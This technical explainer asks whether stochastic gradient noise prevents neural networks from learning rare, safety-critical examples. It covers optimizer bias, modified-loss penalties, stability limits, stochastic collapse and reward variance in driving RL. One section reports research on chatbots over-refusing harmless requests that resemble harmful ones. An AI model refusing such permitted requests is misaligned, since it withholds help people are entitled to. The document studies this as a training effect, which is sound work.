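# Whether gradient noise suppresses learning from rare safety-critical training examples

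## What gradient noise is and how a rare example enters training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions behind chatbots, translation programs and image classifiers. A network's behavior depends on numbers called parameters, of which a large language model can have billions. Training changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to what its developers want. SGD computes each change from a small random sample of the examples, so it is only a noisy estimate of the change that the whole set would give. Some theory suggests that this noise hinders learning from rare examples, and some rare examples matter a great deal, such as an unusual request that a chatbot should refuse.

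### Loss, gradients and batches

A loss function assigns each example a number that is high when the network's output is far from the desired one. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next word or piece of a word. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write the average loss as

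C(ω) = (C₁(ω) + C₂(ω) + … + C_N(ω)) / N

where ω stands for all the parameters, N for the number of training examples and C₁, C₂ and so on for the losses on single examples. The gradient of this function lists its slope with respect to every parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a step the opposite way, and a factor called the learning rate sets how long the step is.

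Computing the gradient on all N examples before every step would be very slow. SGD instead draws a batch of B examples, averages their gradients and updates the parameters:

new ω = old ω − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Image classifiers often train for hundreds of epochs, but most language-model pretraining uses each example about once.

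In practice, developers add momentum, which replaces the latest batch gradient with a running average of recent ones. Adam, the most popular variant, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter. It divides by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients, so parameters with small gradients still move. Learning-rate decay shortens the steps as training goes on. Hardly anyone trains a large language model with plain SGD. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the optimizers of prominent language models, and every developer that disclosed one used a variant of Adam, its close relative AdamW, or Muon, a newer method that adjusts whole matrices of parameters together.

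Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient of a random batch and the average gradient over all the training data. (*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) defines it with the opposite sign, which changes nothing about its size.) To measure it, take the squared distance of each example's gradient from the average gradient, and average those squared distances over the data. The result, Γ, is the gradient variance; in the language of statistics it is the trace of the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients. For a batch of B different examples, Smith and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of the noise is

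(Γ / B) × (N − B) / (N − 1)

When the batch is a small part of the data, the last factor is close to 1, and doubling the batch halves the expected squared noise. The noise is zero when the batch is the whole training set. Γ also changes as the parameters change. If a network interpolates the data, meaning it fits every training example, each per-example gradient is close to zero and the noise almost disappears.

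### One example in a thousand

If a group makes up a share p = 0.001 of the training data and each batch has 100 examples, the chance that a batch contains no member of the group is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The other 9.5% of batches contain at least one. With a million training examples, the group has 1,000 members and an epoch has 10,000 steps, of which roughly 950 include a member of the group.

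The few batches that contain a rare example give it far more weight than its share of the data. Suppose that some parameter matters only to the rare group, so that each rare example has gradient g for that parameter and every common example has gradient zero. The average over all the data is 0.001g. A batch with one rare example has an average gradient of 0.01g, ten times as much, and a batch with none has zero. The average over all possible batches, weighted by how often each occurs and including those with more than one rare example, is exactly 0.001g. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) states the general rule that the batch gradient is an unbiased estimator of the full gradient, so rarity alone does not bias the expected step of plain SGD.

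The individual steps are still very noisy. In the same example, the typical error of a batch gradient is about 0.0032g, three times the quantity being estimated. Over many steps the errors partly cancel while the average adds up, so the accumulated movement is about as large as the accumulated error after ten steps and ten times as large after a thousand. Shuffling the data so that every example appears exactly once per epoch reduces the noise further. Smith and colleagues show that the noise then cancels over the epoch to first order in the learning rate, and the parameters end up where one long step on the full data would have put them.

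The expected step is correct, but noise can still have a second-order effect. Each noisy step changes the point at which the network computes its next gradient, and on a curved loss these displacements may not cancel out. Any argument that noise suppresses learning from rare examples has to rely on an effect like this.

The 9.5% figure is for a small batch. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports a batch of 25 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 72 billion parameters. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, such a batch would hold 5,000 examples, and more than 99% of batches would contain a member of the group. A group that made up one example in a million would still appear in only about 0.5% of batches. The chance that a batch contains a member of the group depends on p multiplied by B, rather than on either number alone.

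The optimizer matters too, because Adam's rescaling can turn an unbiased gradient into a biased step. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) construct a one-parameter problem in which a large gradient C arrives every third step and a gradient of −1 arrives on the other two. If C is greater than 2, the large gradient outweighs the other two combined, and plain SGD moves the parameter in the right direction. Adam, with a suitably short memory, divides the large gradient by almost C. This shrinks the rare step to about the size of a common one, so the two common steps outweigh it and the parameter drifts to the worst allowed value.

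Dereich and colleagues prove a sharper result for a simple problem in which each data point takes one of two values and the best answer is their mean. Plain SGD with a suitably shrinking learning rate converges to that mean. Adam does so only if the data are symmetric, meaning that both values are equally common, and data with a group of one in a thousand are very far from symmetric. Adam's bias is probably small in practice, though. It is inversely proportional to the batch size, and they estimate that, for batches of 32 and a common Adam setting, ordinary learning-rate error outweighs it until the learning rate falls to about 1/400,000. Both results concern problems much simpler than a neural network.

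### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Several things can be wrong with a rare group's gradients, and gradient noise is only one of them.

The average gradient from a rare example is small because the example appears infrequently. In the example above it was 0.001g, and it would still be 0.001g if every step used all the data. High variance means that the gradients of individual batches spread widely around that average. Increasing the batch size from 100 to 10,000 reduces the typical error from 0.0032g to 0.00032g but leaves the average unchanged. Varying the batch size is therefore a natural way to distinguish the two effects in an experiment.

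Sharp curvature means that the gradient changes quickly as the parameters move, so a small step can raise the loss a lot. Curvature and gradient variance can each occur without the other. If all examples had the same steep, narrow loss, their gradients would agree everywhere and Γ would be zero. Two examples whose losses are straight lines of different slope have plenty of variance but no curvature. Smith and colleagues use "sharp" differently, to describe a region where the full-batch gradient is large.

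Conflict means that a step that lowers the loss on common examples raises it on rare ones. It also increases Γ, because opposing gradients lie far from their average, so the effects of conflict are easily mistaken for those of noise. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, show that conflict can occur without gradient noise. They trained an image classifier on the full data set at every step and tracked its loss on individual images. Most images with a bright blue sky showed planes, but some showed other things. Strengthening the link between sky and "plane" lowered the loss on the plane images and raised it on the other blue-sky images. During training, the two groups' losses oscillated in opposite directions with growing amplitude. These images also had much larger gradients and higher curvature than randomly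 chosen ones, so conflict and sharp curvature can occur together in real data.

### Late, never, or only on the training examples

"Learned poorly" can mean three things. The network may learn a group later than other groups, so that its loss falls slowly but eventually gets as low as theirs. The network may never learn the group, however long training lasts. Or it may fit the group's training examples but still fail on new members of the group.

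Whether a rare group is learned late or never depends on the training schedule. A group that needs five epochs will not get them in single-pass training, and learning-rate decay may shrink the steps before the group has caught up. The group is then underlearned, meaning its final loss or error is higher than it would be if its examples were common.

Failure on new members of a rare group is harder to spot, because the training loss is still low. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that deep networks typically reach 95–100% accuracy on training data, even where test accuracy is often only 50–80%. Feldman counts an example's label as memorized when the network predicts it correctly after training on that example but probably would not have done so otherwise. In this sense, a chatbot could memorize refusals to forty unusual requests and still comply with a new request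 of the same kind.

### An unusual request and a minority preference

Suppose one training example in a thousand is a dangerous request in an odd form, such as a request for a poison recipe written as a half-finished museum catalogue entry. The model should refuse it, but should help with nearly all the other catalogue entries in the data because they are harmless. The dangerous request is therefore rare and may also conflict with common examples that resemble it.

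Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied the reverse case, harmless requests that look dangerous and that chatbots often refuse by mistake. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they found that gradients from harmful requests resemble one another and add up along a few directions. Those directions are closer to the gradients for refusing the harmless look-alikes than to the gradients for helping with them. Training on harmful requests can thus push the model toward refusing the look-alikes, even though their labels are correct. Because this effect comes from conflict between gradients, it would persist in a full batch.

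It also suggests a distinction between rare and atypical examples. An atypical example shares few features with the rest of the data, however often it appears. If the poison request produces gradients like those of ordinary harmful requests, training on those requests will also teach the model how to handle it, however rare it is. The request is more worrying if it resembles harmless catalogue entries more than it resembles other harmful requests.

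Preferences raise a different problem. Developers often train chatbots on comparisons in which human raters choose the better of two answers. Suppose 95% of raters want a question about a grave diagnosis answered with reassurance first, and 5% want the prognosis straight away. If the model has no information that distinguishes the raters, its training data contain contradictory labels for the same pair of answers. It minimizes its average loss by giving the majority's choice a probability of 0.95, and a chatbot then optimized to produce the answer more likely to be preferred will reassure everyone first, even without gradient noise or slow learning. If the model's input identified who was asking, or if the minority's preference concerned a separate kind of question, the 5% would be an ordinary rare group and the network could in principle satisfy both groups.

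Average loss is a poor guide in both cases. If p = 0.001 and the loss on common examples stays at 0.1, then raising the loss on the unusual requests from 0.1 to 5, which is total failure, raises the average only from 0.1 to about 0.105. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, make the same point about a data set split 99 to 1, where slow progress on the 1% may have little effect on the total loss. The preference case is worse because the average loss is at its lowest possible value, about 0.2, when the loss on the minority's comparisons is 3.0. Detecting either failure requires measuring the loss separately for each group.

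### Three positions

One view is that gradient noise suppresses rare examples by steering training away from parameters where per-example gradients differ. Its main support is the modified loss that Smith and colleagues derive, although they make no claim about rare groups. A second view, which draws on Kunstner and colleagues, is that rarity slows learning even without gradient noise, especially when many rare classes together make up much of the data (heavy-tailed class imbalance). A third view is that networks learn rare examples readily. Feldman argues that they must do so to reach the best accuracy on long-tailed data.

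These positions are partly compatible, since a network could be slow to learn a rare group because of its low frequency and still fit it completely by the end of training. But they imply different effects of batch size. For the same number of steps at the same learning rate, larger batches should help the network learn rare examples if noise is the cause, but should make little difference if frequency is.

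## The case that noise steers training away from rare examples

The size of gradient noise varies with the parameters. Where per-example gradients differ, the parameters keep moving even if the average gradient is zero. According to the argument, learning rare examples takes a network into regions of parameter space where these gradients differ, and the noise tends to move it back out.

### Drift toward low-noise regions

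The simplest version of the argument treats SGD as a random walk. Let η be the learning rate and Σ the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, whose trace is the gradient variance Γ. One step moves the parameters by −η∇C on average, with covariance η²Σ/B. Over many small steps, the sum of the random parts is approximately normal, so the path resembles Brownian motion with a drift toward lower loss. If each step counts as η units of time, the diffusion matrix D = ηΣ/(2B) determines how fast the parameters spread out.

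Now imagine many training runs at once, and let P be the density of runs at each setting of the parameters. The Fokker–Planck equation, the standard description of how such a density changes, gives

∂P/∂t = ∇·[(∇C + ∇·D) P + D∇P]

The D∇P term spreads the runs out, and the ∇C term moves them downhill. The divergence ∇·D, which describes how the noise changes from place to place, appears in the equation alongside ∇C, so it also acts like a slope. It produces a drift of

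−∇·D = −(η/2B) ∇·Σ

toward parameters where the gradients vary less. A pollen grain in unevenly heated water does something similar. It moves quickly through the hot part and slowly through the cold part, so it spends more of its time in the cold part.

Uneven diffusion does not always have this effect, though. Air molecules diffuse slowly through the gaps in a pile of rocks, but if the temperature is the same throughout the room, the air in the gaps is no denser than the air elsewhere. This is because the rocks slow molecules entering the pile as much as those leaving it. If SGD behaved the same way, low-noise regions would not attract it.

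Whether SGD drifts toward regions with less noise depends on which location sets the size of a step. Take a random walk along a row of states that leaves state i at rate r(i) and is equally likely to go left or right. In the steady state, traffic between neighbors must balance, so P(i) × r(i) is the same for all states, where P(i) is the probability of being in state i. If the walk leaves one state four times as fast as its neighbor, it spends a quarter as much time there. The rate in this walk depends only on the state being left. The same is true of the noise in SGD, which computes each gradient at the point it is about to leave, so the drift should occur. However, the drift describes where most runs end up, and the average step from any given point is still exactly −η∇C.

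Proofs and small experiments support the general idea. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with each weight equal to the square of a parameter. The model had many more parameters than training examples, and most of the true weights were zero. SGD with random errors added to the labels recovered the true weights, even from a bad starting point. SGD with Gaussian noise of the same size in all directions and at all parameter settings did not recover them. The paper attributes the difference to label noise shrinking as the parameters shrink, which favors solutions with small parameters. In tests on an image classifier trained with large batches, adding label noise improved accuracy by around 15% and the best Gaussian noise improved it by around 2%, which fits this explanation.

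In *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) built two-dimensional training losses by averaging 30 functions drawn with replacement from a pool of 30. In the loss they illustrate, sampling had happened to create a minimum that was deeper and wider than the one that did best on the whole pool. SGD still avoided it, because the gradients of the individual functions varied more there. The average test loss was 5.3 for SGD, 14.0 for full-batch gradient descent and about 11 for gradient descent with noise of constant size. Avoiding the minimum was useful because it was an accident of sampling, but the same behavior would be harmful if the unusual functions represented rare cases that the network ought to handle.

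The forum post *SGD Understood through Probability Current* also derives a bias toward low variance. Its simulations reproduced the downhill movement and the spreading separately, but became unstable on the two-example problem the model was meant to explain. The post's author doubted that such models would be very useful.

None of this establishes that low-noise regions are bad for rare examples. A network that predicts common examples well and rare ones badly has not reached a low-noise region, because its gradients are still large on the rare examples and small on the common ones. Learning the rare examples is one way to reduce that noise.

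### A penalty on disagreement

Smith and colleagues reach a similar bias by a different route, which makes its size easier to calculate. They show that SGD on shuffled data behaves, on average, as if it were descending a modified loss:

C + (η/4)|∇C|² + (η/4) × (mean squared length of the gradient noise)

When the batch is a small fraction of the dataset, the last term is about ηΓ/(4B). Full-batch gradient descent has the |∇C|² term but not this last term, which comes from gradient noise.

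The penalties arise because the batches in an epoch are processed one after another. Each batch shifts the starting point for later ones, so the parameters at the end of an epoch of m batches depend, to second order in η, on pairs of batches, one earlier and one later. Averaging over all possible orders gives every pair of different batches equal weight but never pairs a batch with itself. Continuous descent on C, with infinitely small steps, would include these self-pairs. Leaving them out has the same effect as additional descent on the squared lengths of the batch gradients, which split into the two penalties above.

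The derivation holds only if each example appears once per epoch, and it describes the mean over batch orders, not any single run. It also neglects terms of order (mη)³, an approximation that Smith and colleagues themselves call extreme. With a million examples, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, mη is 1,000. The problem is worse in single-pass training, because the whole run is one epoch. If the per-example gradients are heavy-tailed, Γ can be infinite, which would leave the modified loss undefined.

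Even so, the formula predicted some results well for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Test accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 1/64. When Smith and colleagues instead used a learning rate of 1/512 and added the penalty to the loss by hand, the penalty also worked best at a strength of 1/64. In another test, they took 16 smaller steps on each batch before moving to the next, which weakens the penalty but barely changes the amount of sampling noise. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%. Both tests measured average accuracy over common kinds of images, so they support the claim that the penalty exists but not that it harms rare groups.

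*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) relaxes the small-step assumption by allowing the product of curvature, learning rate and number of steps to be large. The penalty then acts mostly along directions in which the average loss is nearly flat, and only weakly where it is sharply curved. If only rare examples depend on a direction, its curvature in the average loss is p times its curvature in their own loss, where p is their share of the data, so the direction will usually be nearly flat and receive the penalty at close to full strength. Beneventano distinguishes this effect from the random-walk drift, since it comes from the dependence between batches that shuffling creates and would be present even in the average of many runs.

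The penalty does not have to prevent a network from fitting a rare example. Both penalties vanish when a network fits all its training data exactly, and Smith and colleagues point out that the original and modified losses then have the same global minima. A large enough network can therefore still minimize the modified loss by fitting every example, including the rare ones. In that case, the penalty can only affect the path training takes and which of the many perfect fits it reaches.

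Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, consider networks that do not interpolate. As the learning rate goes to zero, the penalty only affects which of the parameter settings with the lowest possible average loss is chosen. In the model they solve, a deep network without nonlinearities, this is the setting with the least gradient variation, which can be very sharp. Sensitivity to an output adds little to the penalty if the labels for that output contain little noise. When two outputs have very different amounts of label noise, the chosen solution is sharper than the flattest one by a factor of about the ratio of the two noise standard deviations. Xu and colleagues suggest that class imbalance has this effect too, since it tends to make label noise uneven, which would count against the idea that SGD always avoids sharp fits to rare classes.

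### The penalty applied to two groups

None of these papers calculates the penalty for a rare group, but the algebra is short. Suppose that a share p of the examples all have gradient g_r and the rest all have gradient g_c. The gradient variance is then p(1 − p)|g_r − g_c|², and the noise penalty for small batches is

(η/4B) × p(1 − p)|g_r − g_c|²

The rare group contributes p times its own loss to the average loss, and for small p the penalty is also proportional to p. Making the group ten times rarer therefore shrinks both by a factor of ten, so rarity alone does not make the penalty more of an obstacle.

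A one-parameter example shows that the penalty can even favor the rare group. Let the common loss be w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and the rare loss be a(w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. The number a is the curvature of the rare loss, and the common loss has curvature 1. With p = 0.01, η = 0.1 and B = 1, the results are:

| Curvature of the rare loss | Minimum of the average loss | Minimum of the modified loss |
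|---|---|---|
| a = 4 | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| a = 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |

The penalty moves the minimum toward the rare group in the first row and very slightly away from it in the second. The direction changes at a = 1, where the two groups have equal curvature. A steep rare loss produces large gradients whenever w is far from 1, and moving w closer to 1 is the easiest way to reduce them. The unusual images that Rosenfeld and Risteski found had higher curvature than ordinary ones, so by this reasoning the penalty would help them.

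The learning rate in this example is too large for the formula to be accurate. With 100 examples, one of them rare, mη is 10. Solving the problem exactly for a = 4 gives shuffled SGD a mean position of 0.040 at the end of an epoch, so the shift is in the predicted direction but much smaller than predicted. If each step draws an example independently, the mean settles at 0.039, as it would without noise. At η = 0.001, where the formula is accurate, the predicted shift is about 0.14%.

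Both group losses here have fixed curvature, but training a neural network can change how strongly its output for the rare example depends on the parameters. Beneventano describes two ways a network can lower the variance, by fitting each data point more closely or by making its outputs less sensitive to the parameters. For squared error, an example's gradient is its error multiplied by the sensitivity of the output, so the gradient vanishes if either factor is zero.

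Suppose that the network's output for the rare example is the product of two parameters u and v, that the correct output is 1, and that neither parameter affects common examples. If u and v both equal s, then for B = 1 the rare example contributes

(p/2)(1 − s²)²(1 + ηs²)

to the modified loss. The ηs² part is the penalty. On its own, the penalty is zero both at s = 1, where the network fits the example, and at s = 0, where it ignores it. It is largest at s = 0.58, so it pushes smaller values toward zero and larger values toward the correct answer.

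The ordinary loss always pushes s up toward 1, and at practical learning rates the penalty only weakens that push. When s is near zero, the reduction is a fraction η/2, or 5% for η = 0.1. The penalty would reverse the push only if η were greater than 2, far outside the range in which the formula holds. Within that range, the modified loss predicts a modest delay in learning the rare example and no change in the final fit.

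### Solutions that SGD cannot stay near

A solution may fit every example and still be unstable, meaning that small displacements from it grow. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) illustrates this with a loss that is the average of two functions and has two minima, at x = 0 and x = 1. The average curvature is the same at both minima. At x = 0 the two functions are equally curved, but at x = 1 one is 19 times as curved as the other. With a learning rate of 0.7, full-batch gradient descent stays at whichever minimum it starts near. SGD always leaves x = 1 and ends up at x = 0, because each step on the steep function overshoots x = 1 and lands farther from it than before.

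To make this precise, let x be the distance from a minimum in one direction, and let the examples have average curvature ā and standard deviation of curvature s in that direction. Wu and colleagues call s the non-uniformity. With n examples and batches of size B, each step multiplies the mean squared distance by

(1 − ηā)² + η²s² × (n − B) / (B(n − 1))

The minimum is stable if this is at most 1. For full-batch gradient descent, only the (1 − ηā)² part has to be at most 1.

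The condition can be applied to a rare group in a few lines, although Wu and colleagues do not do so. Let the rare examples have curvature a in some direction and the common ones have none. The average curvature is pa, and the squared standard deviation is p(1 − p)a². For a large training set, SGD can stay at the fit only if

η ≤ 2B / (a(1 − p + pB))

For p = 0.001, the limit is 2/a with single-example batches, about 182/a with batches of 100, and 2,000/a with the full data set. Noise lowers the highest usable learning rate by a factor of up to 1,000. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) defines stability slightly differently, requiring a growth rate λ to be negative at the minimum, but this changes the limits little. If λ is the average logarithm of the growth per step, the limit is still 2/a for B = 1 and rises to about 195/a for B = 100.

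Comparing these numbers with the full-batch limit is misleading. With a full batch, the limit for a rare group is very high because its gradients are diluted, and noise removes that advantage. The limit for a rare example never falls below 2/a, which is what it would be at any batch size if every example had curvature a in the same direction. With B = 1, a step on a rare example must not end further from that example's minimum than it began, and the same is true of a common example.

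The limit could still prevent the network from learning rare examples if fitting them required unusually high curvature. That is plausible for an atypical example that resembles common ones but has a different correct answer. The museum-catalogue request for a poison recipe is one such example, because the network has to change its output sharply in response to a small difference in the input.

Wu and colleagues tested their condition on data that included such examples. They added 200 images with random labels to a training set of 1,000 clothing images, and trained a network by full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 until it fitted them. Its solution had a non-uniformity of 51.7. Under their theory, SGD can stay at a solution only if the non-uniformity is at most 20 for batches of four, or 100 for batches of 100. When they switched to SGD, the network quickly left the solution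 with batches of four and stayed there with batches of 100, as predicted.

After the escape, the network still learned the random labels. Its training error gradually fell again, and it reached another solution that fitted essentially all the data, with a test accuracy of 72.4% instead of 71.4%. This solution fitted the randomly labelled examples more smoothly than the one SGD had left. The experiment was small and used squared-error loss, but it is a good argument against treating the stability limit as a limit on what a network can learn.

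Later work shows that networks do train near such a limit. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define batch sharpness as the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, with larger gradients counting for more. In small image classifiers, at every batch size they tried, batch sharpness rises during training to about 2/η and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. The maximum curvature of the full-batch loss settles below that level, and it settles lower for smaller batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a formula in which this gap grows with the learning rate and with the gradient noise along the steepest direction, and finds the predicted dependence on batch size in four kinds of network.

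Batch sharpness is an average, so it does not cap each example separately. In the two-group case with B = 1, it equals a however small p is, because the common examples have no gradients in that direction. In a real network, the common examples would usually contribute gradients too, and a few steep rare examples might barely change the average. Andreyev and Beneventano report that a chance run of unusually sharp batches can make the steps overshoot and the training loss spike, though their experiments do not trace spikes to particular examples. Steep rare examples could plausibly trigger such spikes.

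*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves a different kind of cap: at a stable solution, the total curvature over all directions is at most 2/η, whatever the number of parameters or examples. An example with curvature a in its own direction adds only its share of the data times a to this total, so one rare example takes up very little of the limit. Thousands of them, each needing a separate steep direction, could together reach it.

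It is less clear how the limit applies to language models, which use cross-entropy loss. The curvature of that loss goes to zero as the network becomes confident of the right answer, so Wu and colleagues exclude it from their experiments. A confident fit may therefore become stable even if the half-learned fit was not. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) finds that batch noise can cause instability at learning rates that would be safe for the average loss. It also notes that directions of negative curvature cause a separate instability, which has to be set aside before a noise limit can be defined.

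Learning-rate decay raises the limit on curvature. With single-example batches, a rare example can have a curvature of at most 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, and at most 2,000 at 0.001. For any finite curvature, a low enough learning rate makes the fit stable. However, the network may still get too few steps on the rare examples after the decay to learn them. The instability can also return if a developer multiplies the loss of rare examples by a large factor, because this multiplies their curvature too.

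### Stochastic collapse

Noise has its strongest known effect on features that a network has not yet begun to learn. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, its gradients are zero on every example, so SGD can never revive it. Two neurons with identical weights likewise receive identical updates and stay identical. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls such sets of parameters invariant and shows that gradient noise can pull a network toward them even when the average loss pushes it away.

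This happens because noise acts multiplicatively near an invariant set. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. In one version, each step either triples a single parameter w or sets it to zero, with equal probability. The mean of w grows by half at every step and reaches 58 times its starting value after ten steps. Yet by then w is exactly zero in all but one run in 1,024, so the mean reflects only the rare runs that survive. In general, if each step multiplies w by 1 − ηx with x random, w shrinks to zero in nearly every run when the average of log|1 − ηx| is negative. In the tripling example, the collapse disappears when the learning rate is below half the value used.

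Chen and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for a continuous approximation to SGD. Let D(w) be the diffusion rate in one dimension, which is proportional to η/B, and let the invariant set be at w = 0. It attracts training if

C″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where the double primes denote second derivatives. If zero is a maximum of the loss, C″(0) is negative and the average gradient pushes w away from it. Collapse happens when the noise increases fast enough with distance from zero to outweigh that push.

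If only rare examples use a feature of size w, then with B = 1 the gradient from each one multiplies w by 1 + ηg, where g is the strength of the push, and all other steps leave w unchanged. In a typical run, log w grows by p·log(1 + ηg) per step, compared with about ηpg in full-batch training. If ηg = 0.1, SGD is 5% slower, the same delay that the modified loss gave for the two-parameter example. For p = 0.001, w then takes about 72,500 steps to grow a thousandfold instead of 69,100. If ηg = 10, SGD is 76% slower, and the same growth takes about 2,900 steps instead of 700. Using batches of 100 reduces this second slowdown to about 5%.

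The growth rate p·log(1 + ηg) is always positive, so the random arrival of rare examples cannot by itself cause a collapse. The continuous approximation wrongly predicts collapse when ηg exceeds 2, because it replaces a few large jumps with many small fluctuations in both directions. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about parameters that change only when their own feature appears. In its model, gradient noise can only slow learning, and it limits how fast SGD learns the rarest feature at every batch size.

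The result changes if common examples also use the feature. Suppose that each common example multiplies w by either 1 + ηh or 1 − ηh, with equal probability. These pushes cancel on average, so they have no effect in full-batch training. In a typical SGD run, however, they reduce log w by about η²h²/2 per step, because a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves w 1% smaller. For p = 0.001, η = 0.1, g = 1 and B = 1, the feature collapses if h is greater than about 0.14. This can happen even when a rare example pushes about seven times as hard as a common one.

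This is the most convincing form of the case that noise suppresses rare examples, because rarity itself matters here: the push from the rare group is proportional to p, while the noise from common examples hardly depends on p. By the same calculation, if the group makes up one example in a million, the feature collapses at h = 0.004. Larger batches reduce the damage from noise, which is roughly proportional to η/B. With h = 0.2 and the learning rate kept at 0.1, the feature collapses with single-example batches but grows at nearly the full-batch rate with batches of 100.

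The effect requires the common examples to keep producing noise, so it disappears if the network fits them perfectly. That can happen in an image classifier trained for hundreds of epochs, but text is never fully predictable, so a language model always has some error and hence some gradient noise. The calculation also assumes that the common examples' pushes are proportional to w. A push that did not shrink with w would keep moving the feature off zero and give the rare examples something to amplify.

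Chen and colleagues find this kind of suppression in a two-layer linear student network that learns from a teacher network. The teacher's input–output relationship breaks down into independent patterns of different strengths. With learning rate η and noise amplitude ζ, the student never learns a pattern whose strength is below ηζ²/2, however long it trains. A pattern that occurs only in rare examples would tend to be weak, because its strength in the average data falls as it becomes rarer. Suppressing weak patterns improves test performance in their model, since the weakest ones are mostly errors in the training labels. But the threshold depends only on strength, so it would also exclude a weak pattern that was real.

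They also trained two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and counted the neurons in each layer that were neither close to zero nor nearly identical to another neuron. Higher learning rates usually left fewer such neurons. Batch size had no clear effect, which is a problem for a theory in which the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, controls the noise. The experiments do not show what the lost neurons would have learned, and test accuracy went up, so the lost capacity may have been redundant rather than useful for rare classes.

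Noise can sometimes help a network learn a weak signal. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) describes an analysis in which SGD with a large learning rate learns a weak feature that many examples share, while SGD with a small learning rate leaves it near its starting value. The result assumes that the network keeps making errors on examples with stronger features, which keep pushing it to use the weak one. Because the weak feature is common, the result does not carry over directly to a feature found only in a small group of examples.

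As with instability, lowering the learning rate can reverse a collapse. But Chen and colleagues show that the longer a network trains at a high rate, the closer its suppressed features get to zero and the longer they take to recover. In the example with h = 0.2, a feature that starts at 0.01 typically shrinks to about 0.0000003 after 100,000 single-example steps at η = 0.1. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, the feature grows again, but it needs about 1.6 million steps to reach 0.1. Starting at the lower rate would have taken about 290,000 steps, and full-batch training at the higher rate about 23,000.

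If everything else stayed fixed, a low enough learning rate from the start would avoid the collapse. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) notes that, in earlier analyses of this kind, the average curvature alone determines stability once the step size is small enough. It then studies pairs of neurons that respond differently to only a few inputs, and finds that SGD can still diverge from noiseless training as the step size shrinks, if pretraining gets longer at the same time.

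## The case that noise drowns out rare events in reinforcement learning

Gradient noise could also hinder learning without biasing it in any particular direction. If the random error in each step is much larger than the contribution from rare examples, training may make no visible progress on them for a long time. Researchers on self-driving cars make this claim most directly, because crashes are extremely rare and a car must learn to avoid them. Much of their work uses reinforcement learning, in which a network (the policy) chooses actions without being told which are correct, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that preceded high rewards.

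### Penalties for accidents

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes a car learning to overtake. An ordinary attempt earns a reward between −1 and 1, and an accident earns −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average reward by pr. When pr is far below 1, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher than a careful one. To keep the probability of an accident below one in a billion, r must therefore be much larger than a billion.

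Such a penalty makes the reward extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that its variance is at least about pr², which is more than 1/p. If p is one in a billion and r is ten billion, accidents lower the average reward by 10, but the standard deviation for a single attempt is over 300,000. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, estimate the gradient from an attempt of T steps as

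reward × (∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_T|s_T))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. The noisy reward multiplies every term. The usual way to reduce the variance is to subtract a baseline, such as an estimate of the expected reward, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

They also point out that a learner needs a billion attempts, on average, to encounter one accident. This shortage is a different problem from noise, because averaging a million accident-free attempts cannot produce an example of an accident. Their solution is to take safety out of the learned part. The network chooses goals, such as a target speed and which cars to give way to, and a fixed planner finds a path under hard constraints to stay on the road and away from other cars. They demonstrated this on a difficult merging maneuver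 but did not compare it with a fully learned policy.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, extend the argument to deep learning in general, including supervised learning, in which each training example comes with its correct answer. They compare two ways of estimating the average gradient from a batch of n examples. One is the ordinary batch gradient. The other keeps the gradients of the rare, safety-critical examples and replaces all the rest with zero:

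ordinary estimate = (Y₁ + … + Yₙ) / n

filtered estimate = (Y₁I₁ + … + YₙIₙ) / n

Here Y₁ is the gradient of the first example, and I₁ is 1 if that example is rare and 0 if it is common.

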